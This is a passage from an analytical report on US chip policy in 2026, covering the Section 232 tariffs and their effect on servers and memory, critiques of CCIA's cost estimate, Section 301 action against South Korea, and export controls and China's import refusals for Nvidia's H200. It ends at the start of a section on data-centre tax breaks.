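A duty only on loose memory chips would also miss most of the memory in AI servers. HBM reaches the United States already mounted beside an accelerator, inside a server assembled in Taiwan or Mexico. Companies that import loose memory chips often assemble products in the United States, and they would pay the duty while competitors that import finished machines would not.

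### If the duty reaches assembled servers

To prevent this, the second phase could cover "derivative products", meaning goods that contain chips. The proclamation mentions them, and in August Politico reported that officials were considering duties on laptops, gaming consoles and data-centre servers (Ramesh, 2026, *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors*). The White House called such reports speculation.

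The technology association CCIA reports in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) that the United States imports more than 95 per cent of its servers, including $86 billion worth from Taiwan in 2025. A duty on servers would therefore apply to the HBM, accelerators and ordinary DRAM inside them.

The size of the tariff would depend on whether customs charged it on the whole server or only on the chips inside. In 2025 CSIS estimated in *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout* that a 100 per cent chip tariff could raise the cost of an AI server by as much as 75 per cent, which implies that chips make up at most three-quarters of the cost. A 25 per cent tariff would then add up to 19 per cent to the server's cost if charged on the chips alone, and 25 per cent if charged on the whole server. Some chips could be taxed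 twice, once when they entered the United States and again when they returned from a Mexican assembly plant inside a server.

Cloud companies could still avoid the duty by building abroad. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) notes that a duty on assembled servers would affect decisions about where to build, while a duty on accelerators alone would have a less serious effect.

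### The $90 billion estimate

CCIA's paper is the main attempt to estimate the effects of this broader tariff. It assumes a 25 per cent duty on chips and on products containing them, including servers. CCIA wants the government to keep the exemption, and its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which would pay the duty.

IT equipment accounts for 78 per cent of data-centre spending, and CCIA assumes that 80 per cent of that equipment is imported. If buyers bear the whole 25 per cent duty, it amounts to a tax of 15.6 per cent on all data-centre spending. McKinsey forecasts $2.7 trillion of American data-centre spending from 2025 to 2030. Excluding 2025 leaves $2.25 trillion, on which the duty would come to $351 billion.

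CCIA then estimates how much of the spending would not happen in the United States by 2030:

- **Hyperscalers** account for 60 per cent of spending, and would delay or move 10 per cent of theirs.
- **Specialist developers** such as CoreWeave account for 30 per cent, and would delay, move or cancel 40 per cent.
- **Other builders** account for 10 per cent, and would delay or move 20 per cent.

Together that is 20 per cent of the total, or $450 billion over five years. CCIA treats each lost dollar of spending as a lost dollar of GDP, which gives $90 billion a year, or 0.29 per cent of the economy. It converts this to 243,000 lost jobs using Okun's law, a rule of thumb that unemployment rises by half a percentage point when output falls 1 per cent below its potential.

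CCIA's assumption that buyers bear the whole duty is reasonable while chips are scarce. Its estimates of how much spending each group would cancel or move are much weaker, because it gives reasons for them but no data from past price changes. Specialist developers account for 12 of the 20 percentage points of spending cancelled or moved. They borrow heavily, and CCIA argues that a 15.6 per cent cost increase would use up nearly all of the expected return on a typical project. That is plausible, but if they gave up 20 per cent of their projects instead of the 40 per cent CCIA assumes, the total loss would fall from $450 billion to $315 billion.

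The 2026 memory shortage is a partial test of how hyperscalers respond to higher costs. TrendForce estimates that memory makes up 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending. At that share, even a doubling of its price would have made the same equipment about 31 per cent more expensive, twice the increase that CCIA's tariff would cause. The companies raised their budgets and ordered more. If all builders cut their spending by only 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in cost, the loss would be about $70 billion over five years. But memory became more expensive in every country, while a tariff would raise costs only in the United States, giving companies more reason to move.

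CCIA's figures for milder tariffs also fit badly with its argument about developers' returns. The last column of the table divides each GDP loss by the size of the tax.

| Tariff design | Tax on data-centre spending | GDP loss per year | Jobs at risk | GDP loss per point of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, servers included | 15.6% | $90bn | 243,000 | $5.8bn |
| 10%, servers included | 6.2% | $45bn | 122,000 | $7.3bn |
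| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | $36bn | 98,000 | $7.7bn |
| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | $16bn | 43,000 | $8.4bn |

In CCIA's figures, a small tax does more damage per percentage point than a large one. The opposite should be true if developers cancel projects when a tax uses up their expected return.

The estimate of lost jobs assumes that builders and electricians who lose data-centre work do not find other work. Yet TSMC's finance chief complained in July of a shortage of construction workers in Arizona, according to *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. CCIA also counts a data centre built in Canada the same as one that is never built. That is right for American GDP, but the Canadian site would buy the same chips, so the $450 billion overstates the fall in world demand.

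### Other estimates and the administration's case

Think tanks have also estimated large costs, though for different tariffs. Long and Ostertag (2026), in *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*, find that a 25 per cent tariff on chips would reduce GDP by a cumulative $1.6 trillion. They argue that companies would buy less technology at higher prices, which would slow growth. Both work for ITIF, a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies. CSIS calculated in 2025 that current and proposed tariffs would add $75–100 billion to the cost of AI infrastructure over five years, compared with $351 billion in CCIA's paper. CSIS made its estimate before spending plans and memory prices rose steeply, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other.

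None of these estimates includes the value of security, which is the administration's main argument for the tariffs. According to the proclamation, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of those it needs. A war or blockade that cut off Taiwan could therefore halt production of weapons, medical equipment and much else. A tariff that moved some production to Arizona would work like insurance, but judging whether it is worth the cost would require an estimate of how much production would move and how soon. The Commerce Department's report to the president may contain one, but the department had not released it when the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent wrote *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

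The administration also argues that its trade policy is already attracting investment. In *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce credits the January trade deal with Taiwan for TSMC's decision in July to raise its American investment to $265 billion. TSMC had promised $165 billion of that by March 2025, before the Section 232 investigation into chips began, though Trump was already threatening chip tariffs.

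### Waiting for the second phase

The proclamation required Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to update the president by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan reported on 27 August that the department had published nothing. Lutnick may have reported privately, since the proclamation requires him only to update the president. Meanwhile, companies planning American data centres had to guess what their servers would cost.

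On 2 September Lutnick told CNBC that a "targeted" and "thoughtful" chip tariff was coming. Ma reported that companies manufacturing in the United States could receive relief and that others should expect to pay. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes the plan as a broad tariff that would exempt companies committing to American manufacturing. According to Ramesh, Politico's sources had mentioned a gradual start and relief in proportion to each company's investment.

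The January deal with Taiwan shows how such relief could work. While a Taiwanese company builds a fab in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned output free of Section 232 duties. Once the fab is running, the limit falls to 1.5 times its output. So a company that planned to make 10,000 wafers a month in Arizona could import chips from 25,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction. A similar rule for memory would favour makers with large American projects. It would also keep prices down for their customers, because the relief would apply to the chips they import.

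Trump escalated his tariff threats on 4 December, when he warned after a ceremony at TSMC's Arizona site that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300 per cent, depending on the industry, according to Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. At that rate, a $100 memory chip would cost an American importer $400. Few buyers would pay that if they could use the chip in another country, so the tariff would work more like an import ban than a tax. Because there is so little domestic supply to replace the imports, a ban would hurt American buyers first, so it is doubtful that the administration would carry out the threat in full.

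### The finding against South Korea

The administration has also pressured South Korea through Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) ruled that policies in 14 economies, including South Korea, Taiwan and China, had created too much manufacturing capacity. Its proposed tariffs are not yet in effect, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026).

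USTR proposed a tariff ceiling of 15 per cent for South Korea. Many Korean goods already face a 12.5 per cent tariff after an earlier investigation into forced labour, so the new duty would add at most 2.5 percentage points (The Korea Times, *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*, 2026). The ceiling could rise to 25 per cent if talks fail. USTR will take written comments until 5 January 2027 and hold hearings from 25 January.

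Chips are central to USTR's case. USTR objects to tax breaks for chipmakers, state-supported power and water for their plants, and Seoul's target of $200 billion in annual chip exports by 2030, according to 정 (2026), *美, '과잉생산' 원인으로 韓 반도체·車 육성 정책 지목*. It also says that two Korean companies hold more than 70 per cent of the DRAM market and 51 per cent of the NAND market. Those figures are slightly above the companies' latest shares, and a large market share is not evidence of excess capacity.

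Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, argues that governments like South Korea's are "increasing supply overseas without actually increasing consumption overseas". South Korea's trade ministry replies that companies decide on investments in response to demand (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). President Lee Jae Myung argues that the real problem is a shortage of chips (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*).

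President Lee is right about 2026, given the rise in memory prices. Greer's argument could still apply to the early 2030s, when the planned Korean fabs would be running and demand might have weakened. But if tariffs persuaded Korean makers to cancel those fabs without building others elsewhere, American buyers would face high memory prices for longer.

Korean newspapers report that the new duties USTR has proposed would not apply to chips (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*; 정, 2026, *美, 과잉생산 관세...한국 15% 상한 유지 25% 인상 가능성 열어둬*). According to 안, USTR's notice exempts goods handled under Section 232, including semiconductors, cars and steel, and an annex exempts IT devices whatever their use.

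The treatment of Korean memory is uncertain. The January tariff does not apply to memory, so an exemption limited to goods already subject to a Section 232 duty would not cover Korean DRAM. 안's account suggests a wider exemption, because it lists semiconductors as a category. If that reading is right, Korean memory would face neither duty, and the makers of other Korean goods would bear the cost of a dispute that is partly about chips.

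### Cutting demand, raising revenue or forcing investment

The January tariff does almost nothing to cut demand for AI chips in the United States. It may reduce Chinese purchases of the H200 by making it more expensive, but Nvidia can use the freed production capacity to supply other customers. A broad tariff on servers would reduce American purchases, though data centres abroad would buy much of what American sites gave up. The prospect of a server tariff may even increase demand for a while, as cloud companies import early to avoid it, and phasing it in would give them more time to do so.

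A broad tariff would do better at raising money. On CCIA's figures, the 80 per cent of projects that went ahead would pay about $281 billion over five years, or $56 billion a year. CCIA does not count this revenue, which the government could spend or use to cut other taxes. However, ITIF estimated in *US Semiconductor Tariffs Could Reduce GDP Growth by $1.4 Trillion* (2025) that a 25 per cent tariff would reduce income and consumption tax receipts by $165 billion more than it raised in duty over ten years. Relief for companies that invest would also reduce the duty collected, to almost nothing if every large chipmaker earned full relief.

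The tariff's design best fits the purpose of forcing investment, since the administration can give up the revenue and still get the fabs. Whether a 25 per cent duty is enough depends on how profitable the chips are. CCIA estimates that production costs are 50 per cent higher in Arizona than in Taiwan. At that rate, moving production to Arizona saves money only if a chip costs less than half its selling price to make in Taiwan. For a chip that sells for $100 and costs $40 to make in Taiwan, moving would add $20 in costs and avoid $25 in duty. If the chip cost $60 to make in Taiwan, moving would add $30, and the maker would do better to stay and let the importer pay the duty.

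The calculation is the same if American buyers pay the whole tariff. An imported chip would then cost them $125, and a maker in Arizona could charge the same price and keep the extra $25.

At 2026 prices, memory passes this test easily. But a company that decides today to build a fab will sell most of the fab's output in the 2030s, when prices may be much lower. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could withdraw the tariff before the fab has earned back its cost. A maker therefore has reason to announce a large investment now, collect the relief and build slowly.

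The record so far is mixed. TSMC announced a further $100 billion on 4 December, taking the potential total for Arizona to $365 billion (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). But TSMC has American customers who want more chips than it can make, so it might have expanded there without a tariff. SK hynix is building a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana, but it announced the project in 2024, well before the tariff. Its subsidiary Solidigm dropped plans for two NAND plants in New York, worth about $45 billion, after SK hynix struggled to get US licences to send chipmaking equipment to its factory in China.

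## Export licences and import refusals between the United States and China

Until this year, Nvidia could not sell China the H200, the accelerator on which the United States charges its 25 per cent duty. The United States enforced the ban through export licences, which a seller needs before it can send a controlled product to a given country or customer. The US government opened the way to sales in January 2026, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. For much of the year, Chinese purchases therefore depended more on Chinese officials than on American ones.

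### How an American licence covers a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides on export licences. A seller first looks up its product on a control list. Accelerators above certain performance thresholds fall under entry 3A090, servers built around them fall under 4A090, and HBM has its own line within 3A090. The seller then checks where the product is going, who will use it and which company ultimately owns that user. If the sale needs a licence, BIS reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS applies a "presumption of denial" to some sales, refusing them unless the applicant can show why the case is exceptional, and judges the rest case by case on their merits.

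Many of the accelerators that TSMC makes for Nvidia never enter the United States, but American export controls still apply to them under the foreign direct product rule. A product made abroad counts as American for export purposes if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the plant that made it is such a product. TSMC's fabs use American machines, and Nvidia designs its chips with American software. An H200 going from Taiwan to Shanghai therefore needs the same permission as one going from California. The rule covers HBM from South Korea for the same reason. A company that ignores it risks prosecution and losing access to American machines and software, which no advanced fab can easily replace.

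The strictest requirements apply to Macau and to "Country Group D:5", the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo. China is in this group, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement has also covered Chinese companies abroad, such as the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company. BIS restated this on 31 May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). According to Quartz (2026), the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained high-end processors.

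### Where the refused chips go

If BIS refuses a licence before TSMC starts on the order, leakage is close to 100 per cent as long as other customers are waiting. Leakage is lower if the refusal comes after production, because the wafers and HBM already used in the chips are no longer available to other customers. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a slower accelerator that Nvidia had designed for China. Customers elsewhere could buy better chips, so Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and supply contracts that it could no longer use.

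Over several years, refusals may also change global demand for chips. A Chinese company that cannot get an H200 may buy several weaker domestic accelerators to do the same work, and these can take more wafers to make and more electricity to run. Chinese demand for foreign accelerators would then fall while total demand for chips rose.

### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS has tightened its controls several times since October 2022, and Nvidia has usually responded with a chip just under the new threshold.

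| Date | What BIS restricted | What Nvidia could still sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Accelerators with both high computing power and fast links to other chips | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Accelerators above a TPP threshold, or above a lower one if the computing power was densely packed | H20, with about 15 per cent of the H200's TPP |
| December 2024 | HBM sold separately | H20, with its HBM already mounted |
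| April 2025 | The H20 | Nothing comparable until Washington allowed the H20 again that summer |
| January 2026 | (Relaxation) | H200, with a licence and the 25 per cent duty |

The 2022 rule limited the speed of the links between chips because training a large model connects thousands of accelerators. Nvidia slowed the links but kept the computing power the same. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by limiting computing power regardless of link speed. Nvidia then made the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory, so it was useful for inference (running models after training).

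The HBM control affects memory makers directly. Chinese designers such as Huawei also need HBM for their accelerators, and three companies make nearly all of the world's supply. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American jurisdiction over products made abroad, and the same rule put HBM on the control list, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. A Korean maker that cannot sell HBM to Huawei can sell it to Nvidia or use the wafers for ordinary DRAM. This control may limit Chinese accelerators more than any other on the list, because China's own memory industry still concentrates on ordinary DRAM.

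The Biden administration's last step, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was much broader. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced accelerators. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, it also added a control on the weights of the most advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training). Close allies could buy freely, while most other countries were each limited to 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s.

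This rule would have capped purchases in countries that had nothing to do with China. Chipmakers and several US allies protested, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. But the rule stayed on the books for another 18 months, which left companies unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November 2026 rule repealed most of it, including the control on weights, but kept the foreign direct product rule for accelerators worldwide.

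### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies while the public comments on it. According to BIS's press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "AI" because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.

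The interim final rule on remote access deals mainly with renting. A Chinese company that could not buy accelerators could still pay a data centre in Malaysia to use them over the internet. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power in this way is not an export, and it confirmed the position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule narrows that position by requiring a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a controlled accelerator knowing that it will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China or another D:5 country. BIS will judge applications case by case.

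"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. One H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. At full load, those servers would draw about one megawatt, a small fraction of what a hyperscaler's site uses. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 reach the threshold.

That is enough to train a large model, though not the most advanced models of 2026, which need far more computing power. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has about the same TPP as the H200, so 758 H200s would need roughly five months for the same run.

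Several details stop operators from avoiding the threshold easily:

- **Linked sites count as one.** Data centres that share work and data over a network add their computing power together.
- **Later changes of use count.** An operator that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence before it gives Chinese ones more than the threshold.
- **Small American content is enough.** A foreign product with few American parts normally escapes US export law, but a server with one controlled accelerator inside does not.
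- **Existing contracts count.** Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, are exempt. HBM shipped separately is also exempt, because the older controls cover it.

A Chinese company could still rent chips from several unconnected data centres and stay under the threshold at each. Ten sites with 700 H200s each would provide 7,000 chips. This would work for inference, because separate sites can answer separate requests. It would work badly for training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and linking the sites would make them count as one. The rule should therefore reduce rented training more than rented inference.

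The rule's effect also depends on whether operators know who their customers are. They have to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, which a chain of holding companies can hide. Nvidia has warned its customers that the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Morrison Foerster says that the rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier deployments for Chinese companies were legal. Cautious operators may turn away Chinese customers who are well under the threshold, which would reduce rentals by more than the rule requires.

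The second part covers five countries that BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Every shipment of advanced accelerators there now needs a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Exporters to these exempt recipients file monthly reports instead, according to The Next Web's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026). One case behind these worries is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

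The exemption changes which companies build data centres in these countries. Microsoft can bring accelerators into Malaysia without applying for a licence, while a Malaysian cloud company has to wait for BIS to approve one. If licences take months, customers in the region will rent more from American companies and less from local ones. The chips will still go to the region or to other buyers in the queue.

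The rule may also send some Chinese demand to the United States. It applies to exports and to transfers abroad, and BIS says it targets foreign data centres. It does not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States, so a Chinese company that loses its servers in Malaysia could try to rent some in Virginia instead.

The third part requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip from a designer without approved status is a controlled data-centre chip, and it gives designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to show otherwise. This makes it harder, for example, for a Chinese company to get accelerators from TSMC through a designer in Singapore. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the export-control system. It will accept comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expect the threshold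 and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main issues.

### The H200 between two governments

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as an import duty. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that a laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they can go to China, so they must first enter the country, which makes them subject to the duty. The duty took effect on 15 January 2026, along with a licensing rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). The rule moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case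 review.

Chinese companies had by then reportedly ordered around two million H200s. If each chip entered the United States at an assumed value of $30,000, the duty on all of them would be $15 billion. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Nvidia wanted payment in advance because nobody knew whether Beijing would admit the chips. Nvidia denied this, according to All About Industries' *H200 in China*.

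On 14 January, the day before the American rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs was stopping Nvidia's H200 chips. China published no ban, but the Taiwanese server maker Inventec said H200s seemed to be stuck on the Chinese side, and resellers reported enquiries for illicit supply at about 50 per cent above official prices, according to Particle.news' *U.S.-Approved Nvidia H200 Shipments Stall at China’s Border*. Reuters later reported the first Chinese approvals for large internet companies, in a story reposted on LexisNexis. Months later, in May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but Nvidia had still delivered none, according to DIGITIMES's *US clears Nvidia’s H200 for China, but Beijing can still say no*.

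Deliveries began in the summer. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, which cites the Financial Times. Beijing wanted most of the licensed chips to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In November, Reuters reported a large stockpile of Nvidia chips there, in a story carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

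The American side of this history is on the public record, but almost all the numbers on the Chinese side come from anonymous sources.

| What | Number of H200s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders, around January | About 2 million | Unnamed sources |
| Possible total of Chinese approvals, July | Under 200,000 | Report in The Information |
| Deliveries to large internet companies, from the summer | About 10,000 each | Financial Times; one unnamed person, via Reuters |
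| Purchase by a university, 21 October | 2 | Procurement result |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people, via Reuters |

Nvidia, the Chinese ministries and the internet companies did not answer Reuters' questions about the stockpile, but the reported figures are consistent with one another. Even if five companies received 10,000 chips each, deliveries would be about 2.5 per cent of the orders. The stockpile is three times as large as the total that Beijing was reportedly ready to approve, so at least 400,000 of those chips could not officially enter the mainland unless the limit rises.

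At full load, 600,000 H200s would draw about 420 megawatts before counting cooling or the rest of the servers, which helps explain why Hong Kong cannot simply switch them on. Each has 141 gigabytes of HBM, or 85 million gigabytes altogether. At the three-to-one ratio between HBM and ordinary DRAM, making it took as much wafer capacity as making the memory for about 16 million laptops. The dispute has left that memory off the market and unused in a year of shortage. Nvidia could look for buyers elsewhere, but it would need American permission to move the chips, which are now two generations old.

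### China's preference for domestic accelerators

Beijing limits imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and its rules reserve part of the market for Huawei and other domestic designers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic accelerators. Reuters also reported that officials had discussed making companies buy a quota of domestic chips before they could import foreign ones. In July, The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could get limited numbers of H200s for training, but that Beijing wanted them to favour domestic processors for inference.

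Chinese chips are better suited to inference than to training. Training runs thousands of accelerators in step for weeks, so a weakness in the chips, the links between them or their software slows the whole run. Inference splits into many smaller jobs, so a company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Inference is also a growing share of AI computing, which gives Chinese designers a large and fairly secure market in which to improve.

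This policy raises costs for Chinese AI companies. The H200 has about six times the performance of the H20, and Reuters reported early in 2026 that Huawei's products matched the H20 but were far behind the H200. A company would need about six such chips to replace one H200, along with more electricity and networking equipment.

Companies that insist on Nvidia chips face higher prices. One person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. Higher prices for ordinary DRAM explain less than a tenth of the increase. An H200 server typically has about two terabytes of it, which cost roughly $40,000 more than a year before at the contract prices quoted earlier. At 4 million yuan extra per server, a company that bought 10,000 H200s this way would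 spend an additional 5 billion yuan.

That quote is an asking price. The best public evidence of what buyers pay is a university's procurement result, which lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Eight cards at that price would cost 3.5 million yuan. The remaining 2.5 million yuan of the quote could reflect the rest of the server, a different version of the card, or a margin that no buyer paid.

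Some of the demand has moved to weaker American chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which American rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, these purchases would be worth far more than the H200s that Chinese companies have received. They would also use memory that other buyers want, because each card carries its own DRAM. The orders are unconfirmed, and Beijing could still stop them, as it did with the H200 after companies had ordered it.

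### Serving American buyers first

Some members of Congress want chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. In 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act. Before exporting advanced accelerators to China or other countries under an arms embargo, chipmakers would have had to certify that American buyers had had the first chance to buy them. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final act in December.

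BIS's January rule contains a milder version. Exporters of H200s must certify that supply in the United States is sufficient and that the Chinese orders will not take foundry capacity from American ones. China may also receive no more than half the volume that goes to American customers, so two million H200s for China would require four million for the United States. American buyers now mostly order newer accelerators, so the cap could have blocked some Chinese orders even if Beijing had welcomed them.

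The promise about foundry capacity is hard to check because Nvidia books wafers, packaging and HBM for all its customers together, and only Nvidia knows which American order a batch of H200s might have delayed. The supply condition is much easier to meet, because supply is by definition sufficient when Americans no longer want the chip.

Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to block an export licence and would cancel existing approvals until the administration submitted a national security strategy, according to Particle.news. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, but the administration still cleared the ten Chinese buyers four months later.

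A rule of this kind moves supply from one country to another. It would mainly benefit the American hyperscalers, which have the largest unfilled orders. A laptop maker in Texas would gain nothing, because an accelerator contains the same amount of memory whether it goes to Virginia or Hangzhou. Chinese purchases of advanced accelerators are already so small that the United States would gain few chips from further restrictions unless it also put its own buyers ahead of those in friendly countries.

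### How much the controls have changed Chinese buying

According to Nvidia's annual accounts, sales billed to China and Hong Kong rose from $7.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2022, before the controls, to $17.1 billion three years later, while their share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent to 13 per cent. Chinese companies therefore spent more than twice as much on Nvidia chips under the controls as before them, and bought weaker products.

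How much Chinese companies would have spent without controls is uncertain. If China had kept its 26 per cent share, sales would have been about $34 billion, but that assumes Chinese companies would have expanded as fast as the American hyperscalers, which had more money. The accounts also record sales by billing address, so they miss chips that Chinese companies rented abroad and chips that reached the mainland through intermediaries.

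Prices in China's unofficial market are the clearest sign that the restrictions limit supply. Besides H200 servers, sellers there were offering servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans, for more than 20 million yuan. Some chips therefore get through, but few companies can buy thousands of servers at such prices. In 2026, though, the H200's price mainly reflected Beijing's refusal to allow imports, since Washington had agreed to the sales. Estimates of the effect of American controls should therefore exclude most of the H200s that did not reach China that year.

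Supporters of the controls argue that computing power on this scale helps a rival's armed forces and intelligence services. BIS's November rule mentions weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The chip shortage also strengthens their case. A critic of the H200 licences, quoted in Abdullahi's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, objected that more Nvidia chips for China would mean "fewer Nvidia chips for U.S. firms". That almost has to be true during a shortage, although it is more obviously true of Blackwell and Rubin chips than of the older H200, which few American companies still order. The controls can also slow China without reducing Nvidia's sales, at least while other buyers take every chip it makes.

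That advantage lasts only as long as the shortage. If supply catches up in 2028 or later, every refused sale will be lost revenue for Nvidia and its suppliers, and Chinese designers will have had several years of protected demand. Opponents consider this the main drawback of the controls. They point to Beijing's refusal of the H200 as evidence that the controls have led China to do without American chips. The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because China was already promoting its own chip industry long before October 2022, and its companies were still trying to buy two million H200s in 2026. The controls probably made Beijing more willing to impose the disadvantages of domestic chips on its own companies, though nobody can say by how much.

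Each country's restrictions also make it harder to see the effects of the other's. Chinese companies would still face the American cap, the list of approved buyers and the 25 per cent duty if Beijing admitted the H200 freely, and the chips would still be waiting in Hong Kong if Washington dropped all three.

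## Limits and incentives for data centres

The H200s in Hong Kong are held up partly by a lack of electricity. An operator needs land, a permit, a building, cooling, transformers and a grid connection before it can switch on a server. A government that controls any of these can decide when chips start running on its territory, whoever made them.

In the United States, towns and counties grant building permits, states set sales taxes and regulate electricity suppliers, and Congress sets the federal income tax. Operators apply for power years ahead and install servers last, so a new rule affects chip orders less when a project is already far along.

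### What a gigawatt contains

The industry measures data centres by the power they can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in September 2025 that 10 gigawatts of data centres would hold 4–5 million accelerators, or 400,000–500,000 per gigawatt. The newer Vera Rubin accelerators draw more power each, so a gigawatt can run fewer of them.

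The table is based on the memory in a Vera Rubin rack. It assumes that a rack draws 200 kilowatts, near the low end of analysts' estimates, and that cooling and other equipment add a fifth to that.

| Item | In a 1-gigawatt data centre |
|---|---|
| Racks | about 4,200 |
| Accelerators | about 300,000 |
| HBM | 86 million gigabytes |
| Ordinary DRAM beside the CPUs | 225 million gigabytes |
| Equivalent in ordinary DRAM, at three wafers for one of HBM | 484 million gigabytes |

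That wafer capacity could supply memory for 30 million laptops, about a tenth of the PCs sold worldwide in a normal year. At Huang's ratio and 288 gigabytes per accelerator, the HBM alone would total 115–144 million gigabytes.

At the third quarter's revenue and average price, DRAM makers sell about 51 billion gigabytes a year. One such project takes 0.6 per cent of that and a little under 1 per cent of the world's DRAM wafer capacity. Huang told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $50–60 billion to build, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia.

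### Tax breaks that raise demand

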